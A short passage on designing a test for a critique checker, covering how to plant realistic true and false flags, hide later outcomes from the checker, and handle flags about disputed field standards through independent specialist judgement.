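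The most realistic false flags are ones the same critic produced and people later refuted. The claim about the air-quality paper would work well because it sounds plausible but is clearly wrong. For true flags, the most realistic are those that led to a confirmed correction. The checker must not have seen the outcome, so the team needs to present the original version of the work and hide the later discussion. The team also has to withdraw a planted false flag before anyone changes working code because of it.

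Flags about the standards of a field are harder to plant because even specialists can disagree about them. A test that included disputed flags would partly measure whether the checker shares the tester's opinion. Leaving them out makes the answers more certain, but then the test covers mainly flags that evidence can settle. For the rest, a team can ask several specialists to judge the same flags independently and see how often the checker agrees with the majority. It can also include some of these flags to see whether a non-specialist knows to pass them on to a specialist.
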